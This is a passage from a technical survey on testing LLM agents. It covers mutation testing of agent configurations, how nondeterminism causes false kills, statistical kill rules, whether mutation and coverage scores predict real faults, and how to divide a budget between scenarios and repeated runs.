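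Removing a tool breaks tasks that most suites already include, but the task-success suite tests only one tool per sub-agent, so it misses faults in the other tools. More surprisingly, the three smaller suites missed more than 60% of the detectable mutants in which a sub-agent had lost its instructions.

None of the 126 mutants in the bottom row made a forbidden call. Deleting a restriction didn't make the tool available in this experiment, because nothing granted permission to use it. The suites caught 19% to 28% of the detectable mutants in this row, and the changes they missed were in the log or the reply. The paper attributes the low scores to agents rarely using the "newly allowed" tool, but that contradicts its own description of the operator. The row for permitting a forbidden tool, where the smaller suites caught 49% to 62%, shows how well the suites catch mistakes that let an agent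 do something forbidden.

The full suite's score is perfect by construction, because the researchers excluded every mutant its scenarios failed to detect before scoring. Under the structural criterion, they excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If all 101 were real faults, the full suite's score would be 0.907 and the developer suite's would fall from 0.717 to 0.650.

The suites also differ greatly in size. For OpenAI's airline example, the full suite has 13 scenarios, the task-success suite five and the random suite about one. The smaller suites are subsets of the full one, so none could have beaten it. The random suite killed almost half of the structural mutants with about 40 scenarios across all ten agents, which suggests that many mutants were easy to detect. Showing that the checklist itself helps would require comparing suites of equal size.

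The three smaller suites are also simplified imitations of common practice, and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, both wrote the messages and ran the agents. The study is stronger evidence about which kinds of fault such suites tend to miss than about how many faults a particular team's suite would miss.

### Kills that happen by chance

An unchanged agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a difference between the original and a mutant may not come from the mutation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with tools that always returned the same result for the same input. GPT-4.1 mini used an average of 1.6 different sequences of tools per task, and Llama 3.3 70B used 3.3. The models' final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A tester who compared replies word for word would count nearly every mutant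 as killed, including an exact copy of the original.

Comparing tool calls is much safer, but errors still accumulate. Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual behaviour on 20% of runs. The chance that at least two of three runs depart is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

A two-of-three vote would therefore wrongly flag a harmless mutant on 10.4% of scenarios. One flagged scenario is enough for a kill, so with 13 independent scenarios the chance of a false kill is 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%. The table gives the chance for other departure rates, using the approximate sizes of the random, task-success and full suites on OpenAI's airline example:

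| Runs that depart from usual | 1 scenario | 5 scenarios | 13 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 13% | 31% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 42% | 76% |

A larger suite can therefore score higher from noise alone. Suppose two suites each detect half of the faults, and the agent departs from its usual behaviour on 20% of runs. The suite with five scenarios would score about 71%, and the one with 13 about 88%. *DeepMutation* (2018) reported a related problem with neural networks, where large test sets killed mutants so easily that the ordinary score was a poor measure of test quality.

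Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduced the problem by running each mutant only on scenarios connected to the part they had changed, but that still averages about nine scenarios per mutant. They acknowledge that individual kills may be accidental but don't report how often this happened. In a smaller pilot, the full suite also scored highest and the random suite lowest, but accidental kills could have widened the gap between them. If the full suite flags a harmless mutant by chance, the calculation counts that mutant as a detectable fault. The full suite then gets credit for detecting it, and any smaller suite without the scenario responsible is scored as missing it.

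For each scenario, the researchers also compared every mutant with the same three runs of the original agent. If the original happened to behave unusually in two of those runs, that behaviour could become the standard, and every mutant tested on that scenario might look different.

The safety criterion hardly has this problem, because the original's harness blocks forbidden calls, so an unchanged agent can't complete one however unpredictable the model is. A single successful call is enough to show that something has changed. For the airline, one refund to a stranger after the tester has removed a hard block should be enough. Requiring a successful call in two out of three runs only hides faults. If a mutant makes the forbidden call on 30% of runs of a scenario, that rule misses it 78% of the time, while counting any successful call misses it 34% of the time.

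### A statistical rule for kills

When the original can vary too, the tester needs a way to allow for chance. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if at least one of three things happens on some scenario:

- The scenario's verdict changes between pass, fail and inconclusive.
- The pass rate changes by at least a chosen amount, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The distribution of outputs or of features of the log, such as which tools the agent used, is significantly different.

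The rule can detect a mutant that fails more often but not every time, which comparing single runs can't do reliably. It can also detect a change in how the agent works even when the pass rate stays the same.

But the condition on verdicts, which Bhardwaj calls the strongest, has no test of significance. In his own example, with a required pass rate of 85%, an agent that passes 180 of 200 runs gets a "pass" because the lower end of the margin of error is just above 85%. With 179 passes, the verdict would be "inconclusive". An agent whose true pass rate is 90% passes at least 180 runs slightly more than half the time, so two batches of 200 runs from this unchanged agent would get different verdicts about half the time, and each disagreement would count as a kill.

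Errors can accumulate under the other two conditions, as they can with the majority vote. If each of 13 scenarios has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 49%. Bhardwaj recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when judging an ordinary suite, but his definition of a kill doesn't include a correction. A simple one divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%.

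Statistical rules also require more runs than Kahani and Bagherzadeh used. On a standard test for small samples, the two-sided Fisher's exact test, three runs of each version can't show a significant difference at the 5% level, even if the original always passes and the mutant always fails. Four runs of each are enough for one scenario, but 13 scenarios with the correction require six runs of each per scenario. Testing all 35 mutants of OpenAI's example on 13 scenarios would then take 2,730 runs, plus 78 for the original. Mutants that fail only occasionally would require many more. Bhardwaj estimates that using 30% of the operators and stopping each comparison once the result is clear would cut the cost by 85%.

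Comparing pass rates for the whole suite avoids comparing each scenario separately, but it makes a failure in one scenario harder to detect. A mutant that always fails one scenario lowers the pass rate of a five-scenario suite by 20 percentage points, but lowers that of a 100-scenario suite by only one point. Adding good scenarios could therefore make the suite miss a mutant it previously killed. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) proposes a definition of a kill for neural networks that is meant to prevent this.

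Even a significance test is unreliable if its result changes when repeated. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an established test with newly trained copies of the same networks and found that the choice of copies affected which mutants it counted as killed. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) instead gives each test a *killing probability*, the share of repeated attempts in which it exposes the fault. An agent team could likewise report, for example, that scenario 11 exposes the missing identity check on 30% of runs.

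Whichever rule a team uses, it can measure the false-kill rate by including several exact copies of the original agent among the mutants. If the suite "kills" 40% of the copies, the team should not trust the suite's mutation score.

### From a mutation score to future regressions

Teams want to catch mistakes they haven't made yet, and the mutants are only examples. Bhardwaj offers a theorem that connects the two. If a suite's mutation score is at least τ, then for any real regression of size δ or more,

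probability of detection ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

Here δ measures how much the regression changes the agent's behaviour, and δ₀ is the average change from a single mutation. With a score of 0.8 and a regression twice the size of an average mutation, the formula gives at least a 69% chance of detection.

The proof treats the regression as a combination of L simple mutations, where L is at least δ/δ₀. The suite misses each mutation with probability at most 1 − τ. If the misses are independent, it misses all of them with probability at most (1 − τ)^L, which is no more than e^(−τδ/δ₀). Subtracting this bound from one gives a lower bound on the probability of detection, and a standard inequality turns it into the simpler formula above.

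This method depends mostly on the *coupling assumption*, which holds that complex faults are made up of simple ones, so tests that detect the simple faults will also detect the complex ones. Bhardwaj notes that researchers have established this for source code but haven't validated it at scale for agents. There are reasons to doubt that it holds for them. Replacing the model changes the agent's response to every sentence it reads, and it isn't clear which series of dropped instructions and removed tools would have the same effect. One change can also hide another. An agent that has lost its identity-check instruction would give refunds to strangers, but if it has also lost its refund tool, it can't refund anyone, so it passes a scenario in which a stranger asks for a refund.

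The proof also assumes that a suite is equally likely to miss any mutation, which Kahani and Bagherzadeh's results contradict. Their task-success suite had an overall outcome score of 0.563, so the formula gives at least a 49% chance of detecting a regression made of two average mutations. But the suite caught only 20% of deleted restrictions. If a regression deletes two restrictions, the chance of catching at least one is 36% even if the misses are independent, and it could be as low as 20% if the suite misses both for the same reason. Bhardwaj recommends reporting a separate score for each class of mutation, which would at least show a team where its suite is weak.

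Nobody has measured δ or δ₀ for a real agent in a way that would let a team use the formula. Bhardwaj reports costs and detection rates from experiments, but no mutation scores. Researchers have studied at length whether mutants in conventional software resemble real faults closely enough for the mutation score to be useful.

### Writing scenarios for the survivors

The tester needs to know why a mutant survived before writing a new scenario. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, studied this in code that supports agents. Their program rebuilds the conversation shown in a chat window from messages that may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order. It contains no language model and always gives the same output for the same input, so chance didn't affect which mutants the suite killed.

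They began with 11 checks and validated them in the usual way. A correct version of the program passed all 11, and a version with every defect at once failed eight. But a mutant missing only its protection against duplicate events also passed all 11. Another part of the program rejected any event that was not newer than the last one, which happened to stop the duplicates too, so none of the checks showed which protection was working.

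The airline could easily have the same problem. Suppose the agent's instructions require an identity check and the refund code independently enforces one. Removing either check alone changes nothing the customer can see, so both mutants survive. A wrongful refund happens only when both checks are removed. To test the code's check, the tester has to send a refund request directly to the code, so that the model can't refuse it first.

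Xu and Tao added a twelfth check for the duplicate-event fault and then froze the suite. Someone who knew the titles of the checks but had not seen their inputs specified ten new mutants. The suite killed five. By comparing the internal state of each survivor with the original's at every step, the researchers found two reasons for the misses:

- Three faults never took effect, because no input triggered them. One mutant treated session names as identical if they differed only in capital letters, but no test used two such names.
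- Two faults corrupted the program's internal state, but the checks looked only at its visible output, which stayed correct.

Exposing the three faults that never took effect required new inputs; stricter checks could not have caught them. Either a new input or a check of the internal state would have exposed the corrupted state.

The researchers then listed seven ways in which inputs could differ, such as whether a duplicate arrives immediately or after another event. The existing tests covered two of them. Before writing any new tests, the researchers recorded which surviving broken agent each of the other five should expose. They then added one input for each and reused the existing rules for judging the result. The score rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and every survivor failed the check they had predicted.

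Both kinds of miss can occur in tests of agents. The 48-hour refund mutant survives if no scenario has a ticket of the right age, so the suite needs a new scenario. A mutant that issues the correct refund but writes another passenger's details into the booking notes survives if the grader checks only the refund, so the grader should check the notes too. Because an agent's fault may appear only occasionally, the tester should also run the scenario more times before changing the scenarios or the grader.

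Xu and Tao call ten out of ten a repair result because they designed the new inputs after studying the five survivors. The second score therefore doesn't predict how well the suite would detect faults it wasn't written to catch. Any team that writes scenarios for its surviving mutants and then scores the suite on the same mutants will see a similar improvement. For a meaningful score, the team should set some mutants aside, preferably ones made by someone who hasn't seen the scenarios, and use them only after finishing the suite. The team also needs to set aside a good number of mutants. Killing 12 out of 15 gives a score of 80%, but if those 15 are a random sample of the possible mutants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

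## Whether coverage and mutation scores predict real faults

A team that requires its test suite to kill 90% of mutants assumes that suites with higher scores find more of the agent's real faults. Nobody can check this for a new agent, because its real faults are still unknown. For ordinary software, researchers can look back at faults that developers have already fixed and see which tests would have caught them. Such studies show that suites that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults, but researchers disagree about how much of this is only because larger suites do both.

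### Mutants and the faults developers fixed

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected bug fixes from five open-source Java programs. From 1,179 changes that developers had marked as fixes, they kept the 357 where they could reproduce the fault and separate the fix from unrelated changes. For each fault they had a faulty version of the program, a fixed version, and at least one test that failed only on the faulty one.

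They then checked whether that test also killed a mutant that the developers' other tests had missed. It did for 73% of the faults, so a developer trying to kill every mutant might have written the test before anyone knew about the bug.

Adding a test that exposed a real fault often barely raised the mutation score. Of the 480 such tests, 222 also ran code that no earlier test had reached, and these killed 28 additional mutants on average. The other 258 killed only two additional mutants on average, and 40% of them killed none. In a program with 1,000 mutants, two more kills raise the score by 0.2 percentage points, so a team that watches only the score would hardly notice that its suite could now catch another real bug.

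The remaining 95 faults had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could imitate 32 of them. Fixing most of the other 63 meant rewriting a method that used the wrong algorithm, and fixing the rest meant deleting code that didn't belong. An agent can easily have faults like these. If an airline's refund policy is based on a misreading of the law, removing or rewording one instruction at a time is unlikely to produce a mutant that resembles the mistake.

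The 73% may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers made their mutants from the fixed programs. A team testing before release has only the faulty version. If the airline's developers forgot to write a rule about unaccompanied children, no mutation operator can delete it.

In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated suites and the 194 faults that some of those suites found and others missed. They compared suites only on mutants in code that both had run. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that found the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it. In four of the five programs, mutation score also tracked fault detection more closely than statement coverage did. But they did not control for the number of tests in each suite.

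### How size alone can produce a correlation

Suppose an airline has a pool of 100 scenarios and 20 mutants, and each mutant fails on two of the scenarios. The agent also has one real fault, which shows up on two different scenarios that kill no mutants. In this pool, killing mutants has nothing to do with finding the fault. The tester draws suites at random:

| Scenarios in the suite | Average mutation score | Chance of finding the real fault |
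|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 19% |
| 50 | 75% | 75% |

If half the suites are small and half are large, the correlation between mutation score and finding the fault is about 0.5. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is roughly zero. Larger suites have higher mutation scores and find the fault more often because they contain more scenarios, so a tester could have predicted their success from their size alone.

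Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) looked for this effect in five Java projects. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. It used 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests, drawn from the projects' own test collections. Code coverage had a moderate to strong correlation with the share of mutants killed, but among suites of equal size the correlation was negligible to moderate. The experiment measured effectiveness with mutants, so it shows that coverage predicts mutation score poorly once suite size is fixed, but it is only indirect evidence that coverage predicts the detection of real faults poorly.

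Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, studied real faults, using 231 of the Java faults that Just and colleagues had collected and 68 from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 test suites of varying size from a large pool of tests. Most correlations between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they drew suites that were all the same size, the correlations fell to about 0.05 to 0.20.

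They also found a reason the score might be a noisy guide to real faults. Most faults had at least one mutant that failed nearly the same tests, but fewer than 1% of mutants matched a fault this closely. The mutation score counts all mutants equally, so for any particular fault, nearly all of the score comes from mutants that have little to do with it.

Yet the same study found that high mutation scores were useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest scores with all suites of the same size. For 197 of the 299 faults, the high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to find the fault. The average improvement for those faults was 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. The correlation across all suites can therefore be weak even when there is a useful difference at the top of the range, where a target such as 90% would put a suite.

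### The objection to fixing the size

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should not have held size fixed in this way. Part of their objection is statistical. Finding a fault is a yes-or-no result, and when nearly every suite gives the same answer, even an excellent score can't have a high correlation with it. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites find the fault, the highest possible correlation is

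r = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area on one side of it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there.

| Share of suites that find the fault | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.27 |

Suppose the real fault shows up on 40 of the airline pool's 100 scenarios instead of two. Then 99.6% of random ten-scenario suites find it, which leaves almost no misses for the score to predict. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the data that Papadakis and colleagues had used. For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests in one pool exposed the same Java fault. Random suites containing a tenth of the pool found it 91% of the time, so the correlation could not have exceeded 0.56. At more than half of the suite sizes in the 2018 study, most faults were found by either over 90% of suites or under 10%.

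The other part of the objection is that suite size is a result of what developers are trying to test. They add tests to reach untested code or to kill a surviving mutant, rather than choosing a size first and then picking tests at random. If killing every mutant takes 60 scenarios and covering every tool takes 20, the extra 40 exist because they were needed to kill the mutants. An analysis that holds size fixed removes the benefit of those extra scenarios, so mutants appear not to help much. Chen and colleagues conclude that suite size isn't a hidden cause to correct for, and that experimenters shouldn't set it directly.

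This means the low correlations aren't evidence against mutation testing. An agent team still needs to know whether 60 scenarios chosen some other way would have found as many faults, because it pays for every run. The comparison of top-scoring suites with others of the same size doesn't depend on a correlation, and its result favours using mutants.

Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on the 231 Java faults. They built each suite by taking developers' tests in random order and keeping a test only if it covered new code or, in other trials, killed a new mutant. They stopped when nothing was left to cover or kill, repeated this 100 times per fault, and compared each suite with a random one of the same size. Both methods beat random selection. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until the suite had covered everything it could, after which coverage could no longer help choose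 tests. The best approach at every size was to complete coverage first and then add tests that killed more mutants.

For an agent, the corresponding order would be to cover every tool, handoff and pair of conditions before running the suite on mutants. The choice of measure also matters when a team wants to shrink a suite. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed to keep their mutation score, most kept their ability to find the real fault. When they kept only the tests needed to maintain coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of that ability.

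None of these studies supports a target of 100%. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2018) measured the burden that unproductive mutants place on developers and concluded that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable. This conflicts somewhat with the finding that the benefit appears mainly at high scores. A team can reduce this conflict by discarding mutants that represent no fault it cares about, which raises the score without adding unnecessary tests.

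### Suites written by language models

Many teams now use language models to write their tests, and these suites don't grow the way random samples from a pool do. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the two disputed studies on such suites. They used 11 language models and ran two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration wrote tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, for a total of 101,123 tests. A suite counted as finding the bug if one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

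The average number of tests barely correlated with the average mutation score. The correlation was 0.03, or 0.10 if the score counted only mutants in code that the tests had run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, so the longer suites go to complicated methods that need them. In the earlier studies, a larger suite just had more tests drawn from the same pool.

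With size out of the way, coverage and mutation scores still predicted which model's tests found the most real bugs:

| Correlation with share of bugs found, across 13 configurations | All tests | 3 per method | 5 per method | 10 per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

With only 13 data points, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.96, so the relation is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

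Within any one model, the correlations were weak, so a team using one model to write its scenarios can't assume that its higher-scoring suites are better. A team choosing between two models could still learn something from their scores. Each configuration wrote only one suite per version of a method, so the samples differed in which methods they contained. The weak correlations therefore don't show what happens when someone improves the suite for a particular method.

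The difference between comparing test suites by different authors and comparing random samples of tests may also explain an older contradiction. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gopinath and colleagues that compared 250 Java projects, each with its own suite. It found that statement coverage was strongly correlated with mutants killed, and that also knowing the number of tests did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random samples within each project and found that suite size mattered most.

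All the correlations in the table come from tests that the models wrote after reading the fixed code. When the models read the buggy code, coverage no longer predicted whether the tests found the bug, even across models. In one example, a method for comparing text wrongly returned "not equal" for two objects containing the same letters. The model treated this as intended and wrote a test requiring it. Mutation scores don't help here, because mutation testing uses only tests that the current program passes, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

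The same thing could happen if a language model writes an agent's scenarios by reading the agent's instructions. If those instructions mistakenly allow refunds for 48 hours instead of 24, the model may write a scenario that the agent passes by refunding a 30-hour-old ticket. The suite would reach that rule and kill any mutant that changed it, so it would score well even though it tests for the wrong rule. Coverage and mutation scores are better evidence that a suite will detect future changes than that the current agent is right. Scenarios meant to check the current agent should come from the airline's published policy or its staff.

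### Whether covering more combinations finds more faults

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* compared metrics for test suites built from factors and values across eight open-source projects, using 32 test scenarios and 295,624 suites. For each metric, it measured how strongly a suite's score correlated with its ability to detect faults. Value combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that a suite includes, was a valid predictor. Metrics based on how a suite's tests are distributed generally took less computation.

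This supports labelling an agent's scenarios by factor and counting the missing pairs. It also fits Sorokin and colleagues' finding that four-way and random selection performed about equally in long runs, where they probably differed little in coverage. According to the 2026 study, a suite's properties can substantially affect how well a metric works. Size is an obvious one, since adding a test can never lower the share of combinations covered or the number of faults found.

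### Neuron coverage and calibrated scores

Neural networks are a closer precedent for agents, because their behaviour comes from training and their code has no branch for each decision. Researchers adapted code coverage to them as *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. They reasoned that if a test suite left many neurons inactive, much of the network's behaviour was untested.

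Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to real faults, as Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) and others concluded. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) report that earlier studies found no significant correlation between neuron or layer coverage and the number of wrong predictions or faults that a test set revealed. A few ordinary inputs can often activate most of the neurons, so the score gets close to its maximum before the testing is demanding. Meaningless inputs, such as images unlike anything the network is meant to handle, can also raise the score.

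Abbasishahkoo and colleagues' answer was to work out what a score means for each network before relying on it. Their method, TEASMA, has three steps:

1. Collect the training images that the network misclassifies and group similar ones, treating each group as one fault.
2. Draw many subsets of the training images, in a range of sizes. For each subset, compute an adequacy score and the share of faults it reveals, and fit a curve relating the two.
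3. Compute the score of a new test set and use the curve to predict the share of faults it will reveal, with a margin of error.

A tester can make this prediction before anyone labels the new images, and so can reject a weak test set without paying to label it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on seven image-recognition networks with four adequacy scores. A mutation score whose mutants were made by altering the trained network directly predicted best. Its predictions differed from the actual share of faults by about 9 percentage points (the root-mean-square error, averaged over the networks). The error was 17 or 18 points for two scores based on how varied or surprising the inputs were, and the fourth score was no use for prediction.

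The shape of the curve varied widely between networks and was usually far from a straight line, so a score of 80% could correspond to very different shares of faults in two networks. If the same is true of agents, a team can't tell what share of faults a general rule such as "kill 90% of mutants" corresponds to until it has calibrated the rule on its own agent.

The accuracy of these predictions doesn't settle the argument about size, because counting images might have predicted nearly as well. The subsets ranged from small to large, and larger ones would reveal more faults and kill more mutants even if faults and mutants were otherwise unrelated. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants a prediction. The method also treats groups of similar mistakes as faults and assumes that the test images resemble the training images.

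### The study that agents need

An equivalent study of agents would need a set of real agent failures, test suites of equal size built using different criteria, and a count of how many failures each suite finds.

The hardest part of such a study is assembling a set of real faults that can be reproduced. Collections of user complaints and bug reports describe hundreds of agent failures, but to reproduce each one, researchers would need the faulty agent, the repaired agent, the tools and records as they were at the time of the failure, and a scenario that the faulty agent fails far more often than the repaired one. Just and colleagues could use only 30% of the fixes they started with, even though their programs gave the same output every time. An agent's failures may also become impossible to reproduce when a provider withdraws the model.

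Researchers could build suites from one pool of scenarios by covering pairs, covering tools and handoffs, killing mutants, asking an experienced tester to choose, or drawing at random. Suites of equal size should have the same number of runs, since a team pays for runs and a scenario may need several to reveal an occasional failure.

A small set of failures would not show which criterion is better. Suppose one suite finds 60 of 100 failures and another finds 50, with 20 that only the first finds and 10 that only the second finds. If the suites were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 10% of the time. With 200 failures and the same proportions, it would happen about 1% of the time.

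Existing experiments each have some of these parts. Sorokin and colleagues compared selection methods under equal time limits and counted real failures, but the systems they tested only answer questions or recommend places. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested agents that call tools, but they used planted faults and test suites of unequal size.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared test suites on the same 46 faults. They planted the faults in three small services that language models had written, because the programs turned out to be correct. Tests written by a model in a fresh context, without seeing the work of the model that built the service, caught more faults than the builder's own tests. Using a model from a different provider brought no further gain. An earlier pilot could not distinguish between the methods because the builder solved 19 of the 20 tasks, leaving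 too few faults to find. The study tested software that agents write, not the agents themselves, but it suggests that comparisons of scenario suites should account for who wrote the scenarios as well as the criterion used.

A team with a few dozen reproducible failures can already check this on a small scale. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called *probabilistic coupling*, the chance that a test which meets a given goal also detects a given real fault. If four scenarios kill the mutant with no identity check, and three of them also expose a wrongful refund from last spring, the coupling is 0.75. For each past failure, the team would look for the mutant or pair of conditions with the highest coupling. If every value for a failure is near zero, the team's current criteria don't lead it to test for that failure. The team has to include scenarios other than those it added in response to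 the failures, because a scenario written to reproduce last spring's refund will expose it whatever the criterion.

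## How many times to run each scenario

A well-chosen scenario can miss a mistake that the agent makes only occasionally. An airline agent that refunds an insistent stranger on 30% of runs will pass a single run 70% of the time. The chance that it passes all of n runs is 0.7^n, which is 5.8% for eight runs and 4.0% for nine. The tester therefore needs nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a wrongful refund.

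The zero-failure bound uses the same arithmetic, but for a random sample of calls instead of one scenario. Rarer failures take many more runs to find:

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that five runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 299 |

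These figures also apply after a fix. If a developer rewords the instruction about identity checks and the new wording changes nothing, there is still a 17% chance that the next five runs will all be clean.

Ten runs count as ten only if they are independent. The tester has to restore the database between runs, or a refund issued in the first run will change what the agent finds in the second. Bhardwaj also warns that some model providers store replies and return them for identical requests, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

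### Scoring repeated runs with pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two scores for repeated runs. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k runs pass. Suppose the airline agent passes seven of ten runs of a scenario, and k is three. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from the ten. Only one of these choices consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five consist entirely of passes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. In general, for c passes in m runs,

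pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

The score for a suite is the average over its scenarios. When k is one, both scores equal the ordinary pass rate.

pass@k suits a coding agent if automatic tests will catch its bad attempts, because the user can keep trying until one works. It would be a misleading score for the refund scenario. A stranger whom the agent refuses can call again, and with these results there is a 71% chance that at least one of three calls produces a refund. pass^k measures how well the agent holds out against that.

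*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both scores for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to grade the fixes. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. The real scores are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and running those tasks a second time adds little.

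### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the two kinds of variation that NIST also separates, between scenarios and between runs. For n scenarios with K runs each,

variance of the average pass rate = (B + W/K) / n.

B, the between-scenario variance, measures how much the agent's true pass rate differs from one scenario to another. W, the within-scenario variance, measures how much results differ between runs of the same scenario. W is the average of p(1 − p) across scenarios, where p is the probability that the agent passes a given scenario. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% margin of error is about twice that.

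Suppose a team can do 600 runs, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10. B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2, as they should for an agent that passes 80% of runs. If the team runs 60 scenarios ten times each, the variance is (0.06 + 0.01)/60, or 0.00117, and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points.

| How the team spends 600 runs | Standard error for scenarios like these | Standard error for these scenarios only | Chance of exposing a 30% failure in a given scenario |
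|---|---|---|---|
| 600 scenarios, once each | 1.6 points | 1.3 points | 30% |
| 60 scenarios, 10 times each | 3.4 points | 1.3 points | 97% |
| 12 scenarios, 50 times each | 7.2 points | 1.3 points | over 99.9% |

If the team cares only about the scenarios in the suite (what NIST calls benchmark accuracy), B doesn't contribute to the variance, which is W/600 however the team divides the runs. For a general claim about the agent, B does contribute, and running the same scenarios more times doesn't reduce its contribution. Even with unlimited runs, 60 scenarios would leave a standard error of 3.2 points, twice that of 600 scenarios run once each.

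A team therefore needs more scenarios to support a general claim and more runs to expose intermittent failures in particular scenarios. To do both, it can run 480 scenarios once each and another 12 dangerous ones ten times each. The standard error for the general claim rises only from 1.6 to 1.8 points, and the team has a 97% chance of exposing a failure that occurs in 30% of runs of any given dangerous scenario. It should leave those 12 out of the average, because it chose them for their difficulty.

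Treating 50 runs of each of 12 scenarios as 600 independent results would give a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure is 7.2 for a claim that extends beyond those 12 scenarios. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 programming problems that 16 models each attempted five times with each of two prompts. Margins of error that treated every run as independent were typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for the same 99 problems. With correct margins for new problems, the data were not enough to distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

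Repetition also helped only modestly, because models gave consistent results. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error for new problems by only 14% for the typical model, and by 23% at most. Each model answered in a single reply, at a setting that limited randomness, so results may vary more for agents that take many steps.

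**When scenarios are expensive.** The budget of 600 runs treats new scenarios as free, but someone has to write each one and check its grader. If a scenario costs s to prepare and a run costs r, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise general estimate for the money comes from

K = √(W × s / (B × r))

runs per scenario. With the airline's values, a scenario that costs $20 and a run that costs $1 give about six runs. The exact number hardly matters. Any number from three to ten gives a standard error within 4% of the best for the same money, but a single run gives one about 30% larger. If scenarios really are free, the formula gives zero, which means running each one once.

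Nobody can estimate W from single runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the same score as five, but a tester who has run each task only once can't know that. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on more problems if repetition adds little.

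A tester can also give different scenarios different numbers of runs. A classical rule called Neyman allocation makes the number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of a scenario's results. A scenario the agent passes half the time gets about 3.6 times as many runs as one it passes 98% of the time. The tester doesn't know these standard deviations beforehand, so the method in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses part of the budget to estimate them. With average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, it reduced the variance of the overall score by 13% to 34% on average, compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

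That rule works well for measuring an average but poorly for finding rare, serious failures. If the agent wrongly refunds a stranger on 2% of runs, Neyman allocation gives that scenario few runs because its results are so consistent, but the airline would want to give it more.

### How much agents vary between runs

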